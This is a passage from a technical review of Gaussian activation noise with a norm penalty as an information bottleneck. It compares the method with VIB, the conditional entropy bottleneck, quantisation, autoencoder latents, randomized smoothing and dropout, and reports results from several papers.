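Few recent experiments test the same network with and without noise. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) includes one on a small image classifier that computes its activations by repeated updates. The network was trained with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on each update, then tested at five noise levels from 0 to 1 to measure how well a confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones. The separation worsened steadily as the test noise increased. With the noise off, it measured 0.753, compared with 0.749 for a network trained without noise, so training with noise this weak had almost no effect on the weights.

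*NoisyCoconut* (2026) tests the opposite mismatch by adding noise to the internal activations of language models only at inference, to make a model follow several different lines of reasoning. When the noise vector was 0.2 times as long as the activation vector, accuracy stayed within 2–5% of its normal level. That length ratio is a signal-to-noise ratio of 25, which still allows about 2.4 bits per dimension. Stronger noise made accuracy fall steeply, eventually to nearly random performance.

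Another approach is to train the network partly without noise. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) alternates between epochs of noisy and clean data. This gave better results on clean test data than training on clean data alone. It also worked better than switching once from noisy to clean data or changing the noise level gradually. The noise was in the data rather than in a hidden layer, but the same schedule would be easy to try with activation noise.

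In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on small pictures of clothing, added Gaussian noise to a hidden layer, froze the layers up to the noise and retrained the rest. Independent noise of equal size in every dimension raised accuracy under a strong adversarial attack from 0% to 9%. Noise shaped to match the changes that such attacks cause in the activations raised it to 35%. Against motion blur, independent noise made no difference (29% compared with 30%), while noise shaped to match the effects of blur raised accuracy to 64%. Stronger noise reduced accuracy on unmodified pictures.

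These comparisons vary the shape and strength of the noise, so they do not separate the effect of the retrained decoder from any effect of noise at test time. None of the four studies measures all three kinds of prediction on a network trained with both activation noise and a norm penalty.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions, so noise in the network also affects the data it learns from. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, identify three ways in which this does harm:

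- A noisy network may choose bad actions and end an episode early, before the agent reaches any reward.
- The algorithm reuses old data and corrects for changes in the policy, the part of the network that chooses actions. The correction is a ratio of two action probabilities, which fluctuates more if each has its own noise.
- A second part of the network, the critic, estimates future reward. Noise in these estimates makes the weight updates less reliable.

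Their remedy, selective noise injection, switches off the noise while the agent collects data and whenever the critic makes an estimate. The policy's weight update mixes an update computed with noise and one computed without it. They combined this with a version of VIB.

In one test, agents had to find their way through a random sequence of one to three rooms. The combined method solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones. Every other fully trained agent in the comparison solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. In single-room layouts, switching off the noise during data collection slightly reduced performance.

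A second test trained agents on 500 levels of the video game Coinrun and tested them on new levels. The combined method again did best. Igl and colleagues also tried using only the noise-free update, which reduces the bottleneck to an L2 penalty on the activations because the noise never affects learning. An equal mixture of noisy and noise-free updates did better. This is one of the few direct signs that noise adds something to a norm penalty, although the experiment used three random seeds and the network learned the size of the noise.

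All the agents in that comparison also used weight decay and were trained on altered versions of the images. Without these, the bottleneck made learning faster but did not prevent overfitting, and performance on new levels eventually fell during training.

*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with the damage to learning differently. It starts with a weak bottleneck and tightens it gradually, so that the policy receives useful gradients throughout training. One agent trained this way to balance a pole still succeeded when the physical parameters were more than ten times their training values.

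### Rounding in place of noise

Some systems replace the noise with rounding at inference. This restores a strict limit on information, since k activations rounded to 0 or 1 can carry at most k bits.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton used this in *Semantic Hashing* to search large document collections. Their network compresses a document's word counts into a short binary code, such as one of 32 bits, and then reconstructs the counts from it. The code serves as a memory address, and similar documents should have addresses that differ in only a few bits.

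During training, each code unit received its input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4, then applied a logistic function to the sum. Noise this large easily obscures an input near zero, so training pushed the inputs far to the positive or negative side and the outputs close to 1 or 0. The logistic function partly replaces the norm penalty here, because it keeps the output between 0 and 1 however large the input becomes. After training, the outputs were rounded to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.1 because many more values lay near 0 than near 1.

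The noise for each document was drawn once and kept fixed because the optimiser needed a loss that did not change at random. A network could in principle adapt to these fixed values, but not when they far outnumber its weights. Gaussian noise worked better than directly penalising outputs between 0 and 1. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues say in their course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* that Krizhevsky later found it easier to use units that randomly output 0 or 1 during training.

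Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to agents that send one another messages. During training, each message is a real number with Gaussian noise added, passed through a logistic function so that gradients can flow from the receiver back to the sender. At inference, the message is 1 if the original number is positive and 0 otherwise. When the agents were trained without noise, the numbers gathered around the middle of the range, where rounding changes them most, but training with noise split them into two separate groups.

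One of their games shows the effect of noise that is too weak. Each of two agents has a picture of a digit and must guess the other's digit after exchanging one-bit messages. Identifying one of ten digits takes four bits. When the agents could exchange four messages, noise of σ = 0.5 was enough, and the reward after rounding was higher than in training. When they could exchange only one, the reward after rounding was about 70% of the training reward. Because one bit was too little for the task, training had favoured putting extra information into the exact value of the message, which rounding destroyed. With enough noise, the messages survived rounding even in this case.

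This warning also applies to ordinary activation noise. The pressure to use fine differences is greatest when the limit is tight for the task, so a tight limit in training does not guarantee cleanly separated codes. Rounding exposes the problem immediately, but a pass without noise would transmit the fine differences with no visible loss. Later methods often avoid the change between training and use by rounding during training as well. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023) compares several of them with the noisy unit.

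### When the noise stays on

If the aim is to limit what someone can learn from h at inference, the noise has to stay on, because the capacity bound applies only to h′. Noise at inference can also protect a classifier from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common answer. They prove that sufficiently small changes to the image cannot alter this answer.

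With two classes, the guarantee has a simple form. Suppose the classifier answers "horse" for a share p of the noisy copies, and an attacker adds a change δ to the photograph. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to δ. The share of "horse" answers then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t. "Horse" keeps its majority as long as

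‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers every change with a norm below 1.16. A change with a norm of 1 could alter 100 colour values by 25 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy, as the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet show:

| Noise σ | Correct on unaltered images | Size of change covered | Correct with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
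| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several later papers that found this trade-off to be inherent in smoothing. Smoothing is also slow, because it classifies many noisy copies of each image. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to keep the chance of a false guarantee at 0.1%. Even if every copy gets the same answer, that many copies cannot guarantee a radius of more than about 3.8σ. The classifier also has to recognise noisy images, which normally requires training it on them from scratch. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) fine-tunes existing models instead.

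Smoothing does not change the decisions of a linear classifier with two classes, because the noise is equally likely to push an image in either direction. The noise is useful only for measuring an image's distance from the decision boundary. A nonlinear classifier can have small pockets where its answer differs from that of the surrounding region, and a majority vote over noisy copies of the image removes them.

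The same theorem applies to noise in a hidden layer, but it then covers changes to h, not to the photograph. The norm penalty does not limit the encoder's slopes, so a guarantee for photographs would need a separate limit on those slopes.

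## How does it compare with other information bottlenecks?

Fixed Gaussian noise with a norm penalty is most similar to the variational information bottleneck (VIB), in which the network sets the size of the noise for each activation and each input. Other methods penalize distance from a point other than the origin, or restrict the representation by limiting its width, rounding it, or keeping the decoder smooth.

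### How VIB works

Alemi and colleagues wanted a representation with high I(h′; y), the information about the label, and low I(x; h′), the information about the input. Neither quantity is practical to compute for a deep network, so they replaced each with a bound. No decoder can have a lower cross-entropy than the uncertainty that really remains about the label, so

I(h′; y) ≥ H(y) − cross-entropy

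H(y) depends only on the data, so lowering the cross-entropy raises the lower bound on the information h′ carries about y. The upper bound on I(x; h′) is the average KL divergence of p(h′ | x) from a fixed reference distribution, as shown earlier.

Each training step has four parts:

1. The encoder outputs two numbers for each activation, a mean hᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ.
2. The program draws εᵢ from a standard Gaussian and computes h′ᵢ = hᵢ + σᵢεᵢ.
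3. The decoder makes its prediction from h′, which gives the cross-entropy.
4. The program adds β times the KL divergence between the code's distribution and the reference N(0, I), then adjusts the weights.

The randomness comes from ε, which does not depend on the weights, so gradients can flow back through both hᵢ and σᵢ. The divergence in step 4 is

KL = ½ Σᵢ (hᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²) nats

If σ is fixed, only the first term can change, so β times the divergence is (β/2)‖h‖² plus a constant, which is the norm penalty with λ = β/2. Kirsch and colleagues derived this correspondence and also saw it in their experiments, where VIB and their fixed-noise method gave similar curves of test error against penalty weight, shifted by a factor of two.

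### What learned noise adds

When the network can learn σᵢ, the terms σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ² penalize precision. With the factor of ½, this penalty is zero at σᵢ = 1, 0.3 nats at 0.5 and 1.8 nats at 0.1, and it grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. An activation that the decoder doesn't use can return to hᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1, where its total penalty is zero and it carries no information.

Learned noise also makes strong signals much cheaper. With fixed noise, the only way to raise the signal-to-noise ratio is to enlarge the activation, and the penalty grows in proportion to the ratio. With learned noise, the network can shrink the noise instead. If an activation has power P and the same σ for every input, its average cost is ½(P + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). For a given ratio P/σ², this is lowest when P + σ² = 1, and the cost is then

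½ ln(1 + P/σ²) nats

which is exactly the capacity. At a ratio of 255, VIB therefore counts 4 bits, while the norm bound counts 184. For the codes of horses and ships at ±2.5σ, VIB counts 1.4 bits and the norm bound 4.5, although the message is at most 1 bit.

Unlike the norm penalty, VIB does not favor spreading information thinly over many activations. Raising one activation from 2 bits to 4 adds the same penalty in VIB as putting half a bit into each of four unused ones. Its coefficient β is also easier to interpret, as the penalty per nat of a fairly tight bound on the information.

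Learned noise can also vary between inputs, so the encoder can give a smudged digit a noisier code than a clear one. But the network can learn to remove the noise, as it nearly did in Alemi and colleagues' experiments when β was close to zero.

### VIB on digits and photographs

Alemi and colleagues tested VIB on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 256 activations in the bottleneck and a linear decoder. On the 10,000 test digits the errors were:

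| Method | Error in their runs | Error in the paper by Pereyra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.38% | – |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | – |

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both discourage overconfident predictions. Pereyra and colleagues, who proposed the confidence penalty, obtained a 1.17% error rate with it, only four more errors per 10,000 digits than VIB. Alemi and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and Pereyra's to slightly different settings, so VIB's lead over a well-tuned alternative is small.

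Results were best with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the KL bound was about 10 to 100 bits. Above 0.01, the error rose steeply as the information fell below log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which is too little to distinguish ten classes. With a very small β, the network overfitted.

Identifying any one of the 60,000 training digits takes only 15.9 bits, so at the upper end of the best range the code had enough capacity to distinguish them all. The benefit there must come from something other than a shortage of bits, such as the smoothing effect of the noise.

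For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues took the features that an existing network computed just before its final layer, and trained new layers on them. With β = 0.01, the new layers reached 80.12% accuracy using about 45 bits per photograph. With β = 0, the bound exceeded 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%. New layers without noise reached 78.75%. VIB with β = 0.01 was therefore more accurate than the other new layers, but slightly less accurate than the original network, which reached 80.4%.

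Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, repeated this design with a different pretrained network and again found that VIB lowered accuracy relative to the original network. Their new objective, which has a tighter bound, recovered some of the lost accuracy. But the bound is tighter only because VIB leaves out the constant H(y). Putting H(y) back would tighten the bound at least as much without affecting training. They instead use a term that affects training by rewarding uncertain predictions, much as the confidence penalty does.

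### Kirsch and colleagues' version of noise and a penalty

Li used fixed noise and a squared-norm penalty, aiming for compositional generalisation. Kirsch and colleagues arrived at the same combination because they wanted an information bottleneck that works with standard architectures and needs no extra networks to estimate information.

They set the noise variance to 1/(2πe) (σ ≈ 0.24) because Gaussian noise with this variance has zero entropy. If the encoder is deterministic, I(x; h′) is the entropy of h′ minus the entropy of the noise, so this choice makes it equal to the entropy of h′. They say any other variance would work as well for training.

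They also tried two alternatives to the squared norm. One penalises the logarithm of each activation's variance over a batch of examples, and the other does the same within each class. The logarithm follows the capacity formula more closely, and its coefficient corresponds to a particular trade-off in the original bottleneck objective. They found the log-variance penalty stable and its coefficient more meaningful, but they featured the squared norm because it is easy to implement. The within-class version did worse. A batch of 128 images has only about 13 per class, too few to estimate the variance well. Doubling the batch size helped.

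In the toy experiment mentioned earlier, shrinking a noise-free representation had no effect on the error until rounding affected the result. With added noise, the error rose gradually as the entropy approached zero. In CIFAR-10 networks trained with the penalty but no noise, the squared norm had only a very weak effect. The suspected cause of this effect is rounding errors acting as a natural source of noise.

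The main CIFAR-10 experiment added the noise to the 256 final activations of an 18-layer residual network, which fed into a linear decoder. The coefficient λ ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10, a range chosen by trial and error. According to the ceiling derived earlier, the representation should collapse once λσ² reaches ½. For this noise, that happens at a λ of about 8.5, just inside the tested range.

Estimates of the information first rose and then fell during training, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described. Stronger penalties left less information about the input and reduced overfitting, but also worsened the fit to the training data. Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-sized photographs, gave similar curves with a test accuracy of about 90%, so the method scales beyond digits. These experiments were designed to show the trade-off and are not evidence of a large gain in accuracy.

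Kirsch and colleagues compared their objectives directly with VIB on MNIST, using five runs per setting. They followed VIB's published architecture and training procedure but could not reproduce its reported error of 1.13%, which their own objectives did reach. Their networks also used dropout at a rate of 0.3, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fixed versus learned noise.

### Adversarial robustness, and doubts about it

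Much of the enthusiasm for bottlenecks came from their apparent resistance to adversarial examples. Alemi and colleagues attacked 30 ImageNet photographs, trying to make each network classify them as "soccer ball". Every attack succeeded on the networks without a bottleneck. Only 17 succeeded on the VIB network, and those needed much larger changes to the image. On MNIST, VIB networks resisted attacks that reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. They showed some resistance even with β close to zero, where almost nothing limits the information.

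Kirsch and colleagues compared their norm penalty with weight decay on CIFAR-10, using the same noise for both. They ran four kinds of adversarial attack and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four. Networks with the norm penalty were clearly more robust than an ordinary network and about as accurate on unaltered images. Networks with weight decay were less robust than the ordinary one. Robustness was highest when the representation kept an intermediate amount of information, and it fell when the representation kept more or less.

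Estimated information changed similarly during training in the networks with weight decay and those with the norm penalty, but the two groups differed greatly in robustness. The amount of information therefore cannot fully explain robustness. This counts against the channel account, although the results otherwise appear to support it.

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, questioned whether the robustness was real. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change. If the loss is nearly flat or very irregular around an image, the gradient is a poor guide and the attack can miss harmful changes, a problem called gradient obfuscation.

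They found clear signs of it in VIB networks trained on MNIST. One attack could change every pixel by up to half the range from black to white, which is enough to turn any image solid grey. No classifier should get more than about 10% right under such an attack, but some VIB networks did, so the attack had evidently missed the most damaging changes. A multi-step attack with smaller changes, restarted from many random points, reduced the accuracy of VIB networks to zero.

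Korshunova and colleagues tested the conditional entropy bottleneck, which uses fixed noise, on CIFAR-10. A common 20-step attack was so unreliable that some unregularised networks appeared to beat a network trained on adversarial examples. Under a much stronger set of attacks, the unregularised networks scored zero. The bottleneck networks' scores varied greatly between random seeds, and the one the researchers identified as the highest-scoring got 15.8%. They call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks add any robustness, but conclude that earlier work overestimated it.

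They did not attack the networks of Kirsch and colleagues. Those networks were also tested with multi-step attacks, but they may have the same problem, so their advantage over weight decay needs retesting with stronger attacks.

A toy problem in the same paper shows why a limit on bits need not produce robustness. The sign of one input always gives the label, and its magnitude can be as large as 10. The sign of a second input agrees with the label 90% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeds 1. One bit from the first input is enough to predict the label, and that bit is hard to change with a small disturbance. A simple VIB classifier also used the second input, so changing that input by 1 was enough to make it predict the wrong label.

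### The conditional entropy bottleneck

The norm penalty and VIB both measure distance from the origin, so they penalise all information in the representation, including information about the label. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck penalises only the information about the input that the label doesn't already provide, I(x; h′ | y).

To do this, the method gives each class its own reference distribution, with a centre m_y that the network learns. In the version that Korshunova and colleagues describe, the code and the reference both have a variance of 1, and the objective becomes

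total loss = cross-entropy + e^(−ρ) · ½‖h − m_y‖²

Fischer varied the setting ρ in his random-label experiments. These also use fixed Gaussian noise with a squared penalty, but the penalty pulls each code towards the centre of its class.

The norm penalty limits the distance between classes, so the codes of horses and ships settle at a compromise, such as ±2.5σ. With learned centres, they can move any distance apart without penalty, as long as each photograph's code stays close to the centre of its class. The noise then stops interfering with the label but still blurs differences within a class. Learned centres also avoid the problem shown earlier, where a norm penalty that suits ten classes can reduce the representation to zero with a hundred.

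With exact information the two approaches would be nearly the same. Since I(x; h′) is the sum of I(x; h′ | y) and I(y; h′), we can rewrite the ordinary bottleneck, up to a constant, as

H(y | h′) + β I(x; h′) = (1 − β) H(y | h′) + β I(x; h′ | y)

Dividing by 1 − β gives the conditional objective with a weight of β/(1 − β). For β = 0.01 this weight is 0.0101, so the two objectives would have practically the same solutions. In practice, any advantage of the conditional bottleneck must therefore come from its learned centres. These give a tighter bound than a single reference at the origin, as do the learned references of Sefidgaran and colleagues.

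### Narrow layers and discrete codes

An older kind of bottleneck is a layer with few activations. This limits how many directions the representation can vary in, but not the precision in each, so without noise it puts no useful limit on how many bits the representation can carry.

Alemi and colleagues combined a narrow layer with noise and a penalty by training VIB with only two activations. The error was much higher than with 256 activations, and the gap between training and test performance was larger, so the narrow layer made generalisation worse. In a wide noisy layer, training determines how many directions the representation uses, whereas a narrow layer fixes the maximum in advance.

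Discrete codes limit precision by allowing only a finite set of values. In vector quantisation, the network learns a list of m vectors, called a codebook, and replaces each encoder output with the nearest vector in it. Each choice carries at most log₂ m bits, or 10 bits for a codebook of 1,024 vectors. An image encoder usually makes a separate choice for each patch, so with this codebook a 32 × 32 grid of patches can carry up to 10,240 bits.

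This limit holds for every input, while the norm penalty limits only an average. It also holds at inference, because the rounding stays. Training is harder because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest vector the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. The usual remedy is to pass the decoder's gradient back as if the rounding had not happened, and to add a penalty on the distance between the encoder's output and the chosen vector. Gaussian noise doesn't need this workaround, because its effect changes smoothly with h.

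Kirsch and colleagues trained a related discrete representation, in which the encoder gives probabilities for 100 categories. It can carry at most 6.6 bits, twice what is needed to distinguish ten classes. Its accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell short of the best results. They explain that the network first has to sort the images into 100 groups and then assign each group to a class, which is a harder optimisation problem than adjusting continuous codes.

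### Autoencoders without noise

A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder with learned noise and a KL penalty, which makes it equivalent to VIB with β = 1 and the input as the target. Fixing the size of the noise simplifies the objective to reconstruction loss plus a squared norm. Kirsch and colleagues also derived this objective, and noted that Ghosh and colleagues had already studied it in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* for reasons unrelated to information theory. In that paper, autoencoders with constant-variance noise had results similar to those of ordinary variational autoencoders.

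Ghosh and colleagues then went a step further and removed the noise, putting explicit penalties on the decoder in its place. With the penalty on slopes from Bishop's calculation standing in for the noise, the objective is

total loss = ‖g(h) − x‖² + σ²‖J‖² + λ‖h‖²

Nothing in the network is random, so σ is only a coefficient here. Both penalties are still necessary, because rescaling the encoder and decoder could avoid either one alone.

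Such a deterministic autoencoder has the smoothing effect of the noise without the noisy gradients, but it does not limit how many bits the code can carry. To generate new images, a variational autoencoder can decode a random code drawn from N(0, I), whereas the deterministic one needs a second model of where the codes lie, fitted after training.

### Recent work on fixed and learned noise

Bottlenecks are still used as regularisers in large models. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026), for example, applies one inside the transformer layers of a model that processes images and text. VIB and the norm penalty both have simple formulas, so neither needs auxiliary networks to estimate mutual information. Zou and colleagues object that explicit bottleneck objectives do need such networks, which take a lot of compute and are often unstable, but this is true only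 of some methods.

Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, compared additive noise with VIB in networks that predict a number from two kinds of data, such as a person's age from two types of brain scan. For each kind of data they computed

h′ = w·h + (1 − w)·ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as h, and training sets w between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5 the signal and the noise are equally strong, which allows half a bit per independent direction. At w = 0.9 the limit is 3.2 bits. Because the noise grows with h, enlarging the activations doesn't help the network escape it, and no norm penalty is needed for that purpose.

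Ma and Yu concluded that additive Gaussian noise preserved the structure of the representation better than VIB did. This supports using simple additive noise, but it is only indirect evidence for the method with fixed σ and λ, because their system learns the strength of the noise. The rest of their system also relies on codes with a Gaussian distribution, which the noise helps to produce.

The closest current use of fixed noise is in image generators, many of which work in two stages. An autoencoder first compresses each image into a code, and a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, then learns to produce new codes. The decoder cannot restore fine detail if the codes hold too few bits, but the diffusion model has trouble learning their distribution if they hold too many.

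In *Unified Latents (UL)*, Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026) control this trade-off by adding noise of fixed size, σ ≈ 0.08, to the single vector h that their encoder outputs. For activations with a mean square of 1, this noise would allow 3.6 bits per activation. Instead of a norm penalty, they use a KL divergence from a learned reference, a diffusion model trained alongside the encoder. Because this reference learns the distribution of the codes, it gives a much tighter bound on their information than a Gaussian at the origin.

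In a typical setting, the bound was 0.059 bits per pixel, or about 15,500 bits for a 512 × 512 image. This is less than half a bit for each of the 32,768 activations.

The quality measure was FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Raising the bound from about 9,200 to 30,400 bits per image improved the FID of reconstructed images from 0.79 to 0.27, but worsened the FID of images from a small generator from 1.42 to 2.38. A medium-sized generator did best at about 15,500 bits, so the right amount of information depends on the model that uses it.

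Heek and colleagues also changed parts of the design one at a time:

| Version | Bits per pixel | FID, reconstructed | FID, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, learned reference | 0.059 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| Learned noise | 0.060 | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| Almost no noise (σ ≈ 0.007) | 0.008 | 28.27 | – |
| Weak Gaussian penalty instead of the learned reference | 0.121 | 1.81 | 7.80 |

When they let the encoder learn its noise at the usual precision, the noise quickly shrank to zero and training became unstable. Starting from a much smaller fixed noise, the encoder learned to add more, but the generated images were worse than with σ ≈ 0.08. They concluded that fixing the noise improves stability and performance. With almost no noise, the reference model could not predict the finest differences between codes, so sending information incurred a large penalty and the encoder sent hardly any.

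In another experiment, they replaced the learned reference with a standard Gaussian, which for fixed noise amounts to an L2 penalty on h. Reconstructions were about as good as before, but the codes needed about five times as many bits by the Gaussian bound, and more than three times as many when measured with a diffusion model. The FID of generated images rose from 1.4 to 2.5. The norm penalty therefore works in this setting, but it limits bits inefficiently.

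Extra activations do little harm once noise and a good reference limit the information. The number of channels at each position of the code mattered much only at the two lowest counts. The FID of reconstructions was 7.19 with 4 channels and 1.53 with 8, but it stayed between 0.42 and 0.54 with 16, 32 or 64.

In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) use noise to teach the decoder to tolerate small errors, rather than to limit information. Their encoder is a pretrained vision network that they leave unchanged. For a 256 × 256 image it produces 196,608 activations, exactly as many as the image has colour values, so its width compresses nothing. They add Gaussian noise to these activations only while training the decoder, with a new σ drawn at random each time. This prepares the decoder for the generator's codes, which are never quite like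 those of real images.

The FID of generated images improved from 4.81 to 4.28, while reconstruction FID worsened slightly, from 0.49 to 0.57. The encoder could not rearrange its codes in response to the noise, so the whole gain came from the decoder becoming more tolerant of noise. The result shows the smoothing effect of activation noise alone, without a limit on the information the encoder passes on.

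### The methods side by side

| Method | What is bounded | What is learned | What is tuned | At inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise and norm penalty | Average information about the input, loosely for strong signals | Codes | σ and λ (mainly λσ²) | Noise normally off, so the limit on bits disappears |
| VIB | Average information about the input, more tightly | Codes and size of the noise | β | Mean code, or an average over several noisy passes |
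| Conditional entropy bottleneck, fixed noise | Average information beyond the label | Codes and class centres | ρ | Noise on or off |
| Narrow layer | Number of directions, not bits | Codes | Width | Unchanged |
| Vector quantisation | Bits for every input | Codes and codebook | Codebook size and number of choices | Rounding stays, and so does the limit |
| Deterministic autoencoder | Size of the codes and slopes of the decoder, not bits | Codes | Weights of the penalties | Unchanged, since there was no noise |
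| Unified Latents | Average information in the code, tightly | Codes and reference distribution | Noise level and weight of the reconstruction loss | Generator produces slightly noisy codes, as in training |
| Representation autoencoder | Nothing in the encoder; noise makes the decoder more tolerant | Decoder | Typical size of the noise | No noise added |

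## How does it compare with dropout, weight noise and weight decay?

Dropout and weight decay are far more common than fixed Gaussian noise with a norm penalty, and each resembles one half of it. Dropout adds noise to the activations, but the noise grows with them. Weight decay is an L2 penalty on the weights rather than the activations. Both differences matter because the limit on information depends on keeping the noise at a fixed size and penalising large activations, which would otherwise make the noise negligible.

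### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability r, the dropout rate, and keeps the rest. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes this as training a collection of 2ⁿ thinned networks that share their weights, where n is the number of units. Because any other unit may be dropped, each unit has to learn something useful on its own instead of correcting the mistakes of specific other units.

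All units are present at inference, so with a dropout rate r of 0.5, the next layer would receive about twice the input it had in training. To correct for this, Srivastava and colleagues multiplied the weights by 1 − r at inference. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues point out in *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) that standard software libraries instead divide the surviving activations by 1 − r during training and leave the weights unchanged at inference. Both methods keep the average input to the next layer the same. On handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 noisy passes to match the accuracy of a single rescaled pass, and more passes improved accuracy only slightly.

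Unlike Gaussian noise, dropout erases some activations and passes on the others exactly. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat it as a channel that erases a fraction r of the units. A layer that could carry C bits without dropout can still carry about C(1 − r) bits with it if the code is redundant enough to recover from the erasures. Without redundancy, each dropout layer loses the same fraction of what remains. At a rate of 0.5, 256 bits would shrink to 32 after three layers, while a redundant code could carry 128 through all three.

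But C has no useful limit in a layer of real-valued activations. If an encoder wrote the whole photograph into the decimal places of every activation, the photograph could be recovered from any one activation that dropout didn't zero. Dropout makes such codes hard to learn, but it doesn't rule them out.

Dropout does not always prevent overfitting. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a network on only 100 or 500 digits, dropout did not improve its performance, because the network had enough parameters to overfit despite the noise.

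### Noise that grows with the activation

Gaussian dropout replaces the on-off noise with a Gaussian factor whose mean is 1:

h′ = h(1 + κε)

The number κ sets the relative size of the noise. If κ² = r/(1 − r), where r is the dropout rate, the noise factor has the same mean and variance as in ordinary dropout, so a rate of 0.5 corresponds to κ = 1. Srivastava and colleagues found that Gaussian dropout worked as well as ordinary dropout or slightly better. Over ten random seeds, Gaussian dropout had an error of 0.95% on digits and 12.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.08% and 12.6% for ordinary dropout.

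With Gaussian dropout, the noise in h′ has standard deviation κ|h|, so doubling the activation doubles the noise and the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 1/κ². If the encoder represents horses and ships as ±a, additive noise with σ = 1 puts 16% of codes on the wrong side of zero at a = 1, but only 0.13% at a = 3. With Gaussian dropout and κ = 1, the share is 16% whether a is 1, 3 or 1,000. Enlarging h therefore doesn't help the encoder overcome the noise, as it would with additive noise and no norm penalty.

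Adding an L2 penalty on the activations would do little to limit information under multiplicative noise. The encoder could divide h by a thousand, which would shrink the noise by the same factor, and the decoder could multiply the result back. If the noise's standard deviation is 0.3 times the activation's size (κ = 0.3), an activation of +0.001 or −0.001 keeps its sign more than 99.9% of the time, whereas additive noise with σ = 1 would hide the sign almost completely. An activation of exactly zero receives no multiplicative noise.

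Li and Liu (2016) note a drawback of multiplicative noise in *Whiteout*. It can make an already large activation extreme, which additive noise of constant size does not do.

### The penalties in a linear model

In a linear model one can average out the noise and see what remains. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, did this for both kinds of noise. Let wⱼ be the decoder's weight on activation j, and Pⱼ the mean square of that activation over the training set. With one output and the squared loss, the noise adds the following to the average error:

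| Training method | Added to the average squared error | Effect of halving h and doubling w |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | σ² Σ wⱼ² | Penalty quadruples |
| Dropout, ordinary or Gaussian | κ² Σ Pⱼwⱼ² | No change |
| Additive noise with norm penalty | σ² Σ wⱼ² + λ Σ Pⱼ | First term quadruples, second falls to a quarter |
| Dropout with norm penalty | κ² Σ Pⱼwⱼ² + λ Σ Pⱼ | First term stays the same, second falls to a quarter |

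The norm penalty determines a particular scale for h only if the noise is additive. With dropout, shrinking h always lowers the total loss.

Dropout and additive noise with a norm penalty also treat redundancy differently. Suppose the decoder needs a signal of size a. If one activation carries it, dropout adds a penalty of κ²a². If k activations each carry an equal part, their independent noises partly cancel and the penalty falls to κ²a²/k. Spreading the signal this way doesn't lower the penalty under additive noise with a norm penalty, which treats all directions in the layer alike.

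The discount weakens dropout in wide layers. In the earlier linear example, the target varied in three directions with standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.05, and noise with the norm penalty subtracted 0.1 from each standard deviation, which removed the third direction. Dropout also subtracts the same amount from every direction if the encoder can spread its signals freely, but that amount is κ²/k times the sum of the standard deviations left after the subtraction. With κ = 1, it is about 0.21 in a layer of 10 activations, which removes the third direction, and about 0.01 in a layer of 256, which leaves all three.

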